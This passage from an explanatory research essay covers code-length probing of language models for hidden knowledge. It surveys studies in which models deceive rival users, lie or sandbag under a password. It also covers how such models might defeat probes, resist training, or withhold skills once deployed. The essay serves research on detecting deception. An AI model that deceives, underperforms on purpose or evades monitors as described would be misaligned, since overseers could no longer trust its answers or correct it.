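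The same saving also rewards a model for continuing a false text with more falsehoods, so it encourages the model to represent the truth but not to state it. "Truth" in this experiment also means the most common answer in the training data. If most texts repeated a misconception, the network would learn to treat it as true and its correction as the anomaly.

Real falsehoods, unlike those in the synthetic corpora, have consequences that can conflict with other facts, which might help a model favour the truth. Krestnikov tried adding steps that checked coherent errors against another kind of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models and from 51.4% to 60.5% in those with 86 million parameters. Without the aggregate share for this condition, it is unclear whether the checks made the models favour the truth or only made the errors more varied.

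## Distribution shift and models that hide what they know

In Krestnikov's experiments, the same correct rules had an advantage in one corpus and none in another, because the errors around them differed. Every code length depends on the data in this way, so the total can change when the questions change, even if the model stays the same.

In the worked example, the probe on representation A ended at 0.2 bits per label, so it gave each correct label a probability of about 0.87. If it is just as confident on a new kind of question but is right only half the time, each label it gets wrong takes about 2.95 bits to encode, and the average rises to about 1.6 bits. The probe's excess description length (EDL) is its prequential code length minus the bits needed to encode the same number of new labels. It was 130 bits on the original questions, but with the new questions as the test set it is 330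 − 1,575 = −1,245 bits.

A probe with a negative EDL hasn't lost anything it learned. Donoway and colleagues point out that a large negative EDL, though not a valid code length, shows that a model has absorbed information specific to its training data. They also warn that a model may understand a subject deeply and still have a low EDL because the test questions come from a different distribution.

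### What compression guarantees about new data

It would help to have a proof that a model which compresses its training labels well will also do well on new ones. Yang and colleagues attempt one using the regret, which is the prequential code length minus the code length of the same labels under the fully trained network. Their main theorem is that, on average,

regret ≥ H(θ|X) − H(θ|X, Y),

where θ stands for the final weights, X for the training inputs and Y for their labels. H(θ|X) is the uncertainty about the weights for someone who knows the inputs and the training procedure, and H(θ|X, Y) is what remains once that person also knows the labels. If training involves no chance, nothing remains, and the right-hand side is the average number of bits needed to describe the weights. This makes precise the idea that the labels sent early in a prequential code include a description of the model.

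The theorem requires the trained network to give the actual training labels at least as much probability as someone could assign to them from knowing the weights. This holds if the network fits its labels closely and many other sets of labels would have produced the same weights. Nobody can check this condition directly. Changing one label usually alters at least the last digits of some weights, so the weights may well identify the labels. The inequality can then fail, but only by the code length of the training labels under the trained network, which is small if the fit is close.

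Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test error. They draw m + n labelled examples and split them at random into m for training and n for testing. The bound rules out a number of test errors if a random split would produce it with a probability below

δ / (2 × number of possible splits) × 2^(−2 × expected regret / δ),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. A lower regret raises this threshold and so should rule out more. But the number of possible splits makes the threshold too low to rule out anything. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. The chance that a random split puts all the errors in the test set is 1 divided by the number of possible splits, which is always above the threshold. With two training and two test examples there are six splits, so the chance is about 0.17, while the threshold at 95% confidence is at most 0.004. As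 stated, the bound therefore allows every test answer to be wrong, and so does the version for training that involves chance.

The experiments are more encouraging. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.72 for the best earlier measure. Part of this correlation is built in, because the regret per image and the generalisation gap in loss are both a loss on new images minus the training loss. For regret, the loss on new images is an average over blocks that the sender encodes before the network has trained on them, and the training loss is the final one. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, three of 99 networks had negative regret because they had barely learned their training data.

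All the test images came from the same collections as the training images. Neither the theorems nor the experiments apply to a probe trained on one kind of question and used on another.

### When a shortcut has the shorter code

Distribution shift does the most damage when a model has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use the two-part code in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to predict when a model will learn one. A rule that takes L bits to describe and leaves a loss of ℓ bits per label has a total code length of L + N × ℓ bits on N labels. As N grows, the loss matters more relative to the length of the description.

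The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always determined the label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. A colour rule leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per label, while a perfect shape rule leaves none. As an invented example, suppose the colour rule takes 50 bits to describe and the shape rule takes 2,000.

| Training labels | Colour rule: total bits | Shape rule: total bits |
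|---|---|---|
| 500 | 456 | 2,000 |
| 2,400 | 1,997 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 8,163 | 2,000 |

The totals are equal at (2,000 − 50) / 0.81 ≈ 2,400 labels. With fewer labels, an ideal compressor uses colour. If the link between colour and label then reverses in the test data, the code length rises from 0.81 to about 1.6 bits per label.

More data can also lead a model to learn a worse rule. In another setting, shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. A watermark combined with the colour predicted it perfectly, but using the watermark meant memorising 100 random patterns. The shape rule leaves a loss of 0.61 bits per label. If memorising the patterns takes 6,000 bits more than learning the shapes, the watermark rule has the shorter total code beyond about 9,800 labels. That rule fails as soon as the watermarks change. With less training data, the more robust shape rule would still have had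 the shorter code.

Marty and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded when the networks switched from one feature to another. The observed switching points correlated with the predicted ones at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. The images were simple, and the researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it in isolation. The result therefore shows that the speed of learning each feature alone predicts which one a network will use when both are available, but not that networks prefer short descriptions as such.

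Pretraining changes the description lengths because a pretrained network already contains parts of some rules. Marty and colleagues expect this to let networks learn complex, robust rules from smaller datasets. Pretraining could likewise reduce the data a language model needs to learn to predict what people believe.

### Two readings of "true"

In the colour example, more data eventually favours the shape rule because colour and label disagree in a quarter of cases. If two rules agree on every training example, they have the same loss, and their total description lengths differ by the same number of bits whether there are a thousand labels or a million. The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every training example when nobody makes labelling mistakes.

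Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a small version of this problem. A system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. On ally trials, the true bit always matches the answer the task prescribes, so a probe trained only on those trials gets the same labels whether they are meant to represent the true bit or the prescribed answer.

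Jayabahu scored the probes on rival trials by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the ranking is backwards. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that deceived rivals every time, the probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 at the same layer. The model therefore still represented the truth in a form that a probe could easily read, though the low score alone could have suggested otherwise.

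Training a probe on ally trials does not always produce this reversal. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, regardless of the secret bit, and probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969. The prompt used to train the probe can also matter. On one prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained with that prompt scored 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained with another prompt scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on ally trials.

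The code length would therefore depend on which probe the sender used. Encoding the true bits on rival trials with a fixed probe tests whether what the probe learned from ally trials carries over. Training a new probe on the rival trials, with a fresh prequential code, tests whether the information is present. For the Gemma model, the fixed probe would probably need more than one bit per label, and the new probe well under one.

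The new probe requires correct labels for cases of deception, which may be unavailable if nobody has caught the model lying. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the probes may have read a copy of it rather than something the model had worked out. When models had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial could read it only in later layers, and no model deceived reliably.

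### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had earlier tested a wider range of questions. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve tasks each, giving 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. On the addition task, for example, a model with Bob in the prompt accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

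The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's game, the training labels fit two readings, because Alice's answers are both true and what the model will say. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe that follows Bob's mistakes and one that reads the truth in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 on a range from 0.53 to 0.87. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead, so the result depends on choosing the right layer.

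Methods without labels did worse with more data. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Writing the prompts in many styles also hurt. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the average over all methods from 63% to 41%, though adding the same closing question to every prompt raised the average back to 61%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag Bob's prompts without any examples of wrong answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were for new questions. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. The scores were lower on the three tasks where fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour least, which suggests that the detectors picked up the change in behaviour and not just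 the name.

These models learned the tasks in pretraining, and fine-tuning then taught them to answer wrongly, in most cases by changing only a small adapter. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for adapters on the same models. Recovering what a model knows might be harder if the model had learned to deceive throughout its training.

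### Whether probes transfer

Results from 2025 and 2026 differ on how well truth probes transfer to new tasks. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on multiple-choice exam questions than probes trained on those questions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that transfer depends heavily on the layer. Probes trained on plain statements in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on such statements but classified those containing "not" almost exactly backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

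How well a truth probe transfers also depends on the kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes for each kind worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction. A probe trained on all these kinds together did well on every one. A probe's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that the model has no general representation of truth, because the probe's training data may not have singled out that representation.

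The same study suggests that post-training makes sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version, both too low to rely on.

A probe can also transfer well without detecting lies. *Rift* (2026) reports perfect transfer between lies about different subjects, but every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short direct question, so the probe may have detected the prompt rather than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on role-play, likewise treats their training data as the biggest difference between them.

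Lies about knowledge are an especially relevant test because the model denies knowing something it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of its datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions they answered correctly elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 there on Llama-3.3-70B. Simply checking whether the reply denied knowledge, without access to the activations, scored 0.916 because nearly all the lies were denials.

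To remove this clue, the researchers compared only replies with the same words, "I do not know the answer." They built a detector from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The detector separated lies from honest denials clearly on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. When Al Zami and colleagues set six detectors to flag only 1% of honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

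In the middle layer of the Llama model, a standard probe ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. The misplaced threshold would show up in a code length but does not affect AUROC.

Some detectors may also fail because the model being tested has no hidden belief to detect. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Cooney and colleagues showing that models fine-tuned to lie often don't hold the belief they deny. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained lying models whose beliefs they could verify. Detectors based on activations did much worse on those models, while a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well.

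### Deliberately hidden skills

A hidden skill is easier to study than a hidden belief, because researchers can check whether the model performs the task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 study, used models that show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the skill without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

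Hofstätter and colleagues also made more resistant models with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal processing behind the skill. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, but steering, which alters activations while the model runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill in the more resistant models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible and found signs that combining methods helps.

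*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) partly reverses the result on steering. In eleven password-locked models, a more targeted change to the activations elicited hidden skills as well as fine-tuning did, but it recovered nothing from circuit-broken models. A failure to elicit a skill may therefore be due as much to the method as to the model.

### Stored plainly but not said

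A model's activations may represent the truth clearly while its answers contradict it. Suppose such a model answers 300 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrongly, assigning probability 0.95 to each answer it gives. Encoding the true answers with its output probabilities takes about 1,350 bits, more than the 1,000 bits of the uniform code. If a probe needs only 330 bits, the activations seem to contain much information that is not apparent from the answers. As with *Inside-Out*, a fair comparison would also train a classifier on the questions and the model's answers, since that classifier could learn when the answers are false.

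Fine-tuning on correct answers should also take few bits here. The closest test is Donoway's experiment with a skill taught beforehand, but that model wasn't hiding the skill. Kane and colleagues looked for hidden tendencies but counted trained parameters, not bits. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a code-length measure to a model trained to withhold what it knows.

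Other methods have recovered knowledge that a model was trained to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Quirky models would suit a test using code lengths, because every question has both a true label and Bob's label. Researchers could measure how many bits it takes to encode each set of labels given the same activations, layer by layer.

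### Costly to read

A model might instead encode the truth in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose a layer records which answer the model will give and whether the user is a rival, and the model gives false answers only to rivals. If half the users are rivals, neither fact alone gives any information about the truth. A linear probe given only these two facts needs one bit per label no matter how many examples it is trained on, the same as if the layer held no information about the truth. A probe with a small hidden layer could learn to combine the two facts, and would then need almost no bits per label.

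A measured code length is only an upper bound, so a long one can't distinguish a model that hides information from one that lacks it. A more powerful probe helps, but researchers would have to check it on a model known to lack the information.

Fine-tuning may give a different result from probing, because it can use the model's own later layers to decode the information. A long probe code, combined with a low EDL and a large improvement from fine-tuning, would suggest knowledge that is hard to extract with a probe but easy for the model to use. Circuit-broken models would be good candidates for this test, since fine-tuning worked on them where less resource-intensive methods failed. Researchers have measured in bits how easily grammatical information can be extracted, but apparently haven't done so for anything a model was trained to conceal.

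### When the model resists training

EDL assumes that a model's predictions improve as soon as training gives it the information to improve them. A model that deliberately underperforms could break this assumption. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 yes/no labels.

| Model | Cost of training labels | Cost of 1,000 new labels | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the skill and shows it quickly | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
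| Has the skill and resists until label 500 | 500 bits | 0 bits | 500 bits |
| Learns the skill from the labels | 500 bits | 0 bits | 500 bits |
| Has the skill and resists throughout | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| Lacks the skill and learns nothing | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

EDL does not distinguish a model that resists until label 500 from one that learns the skill, or a model that resists throughout from one that never learns. The shape of the learning curve might help in some of these cases, since resistance could end abruptly, but real learning can be abrupt too.

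How far a model could resist training depends on the method. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the right answers, so the model can't avoid them by withholding its own. Reinforcement learning works only with answers the model produces, so if the model never produces a good one, there is nothing to reward. Models can also learn to defeat a probe. Jayabahu cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which training against monitors made some kinds of probe highly vulnerable, while others stayed robust.

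Password-locked models are a weak substitute for models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models. No description-length study appears to have tested a model that resists training.

A model could also show the skill during training and testing, then withhold it again once deployed. Its EDL would then be 10 bits, as in the first row of the table, although each label might take a full bit to encode after deployment. This would be a distribution shift that the model had detected. Testers could measure it only with questions that the model couldn't distinguish from real use, and they would need the correct answers.
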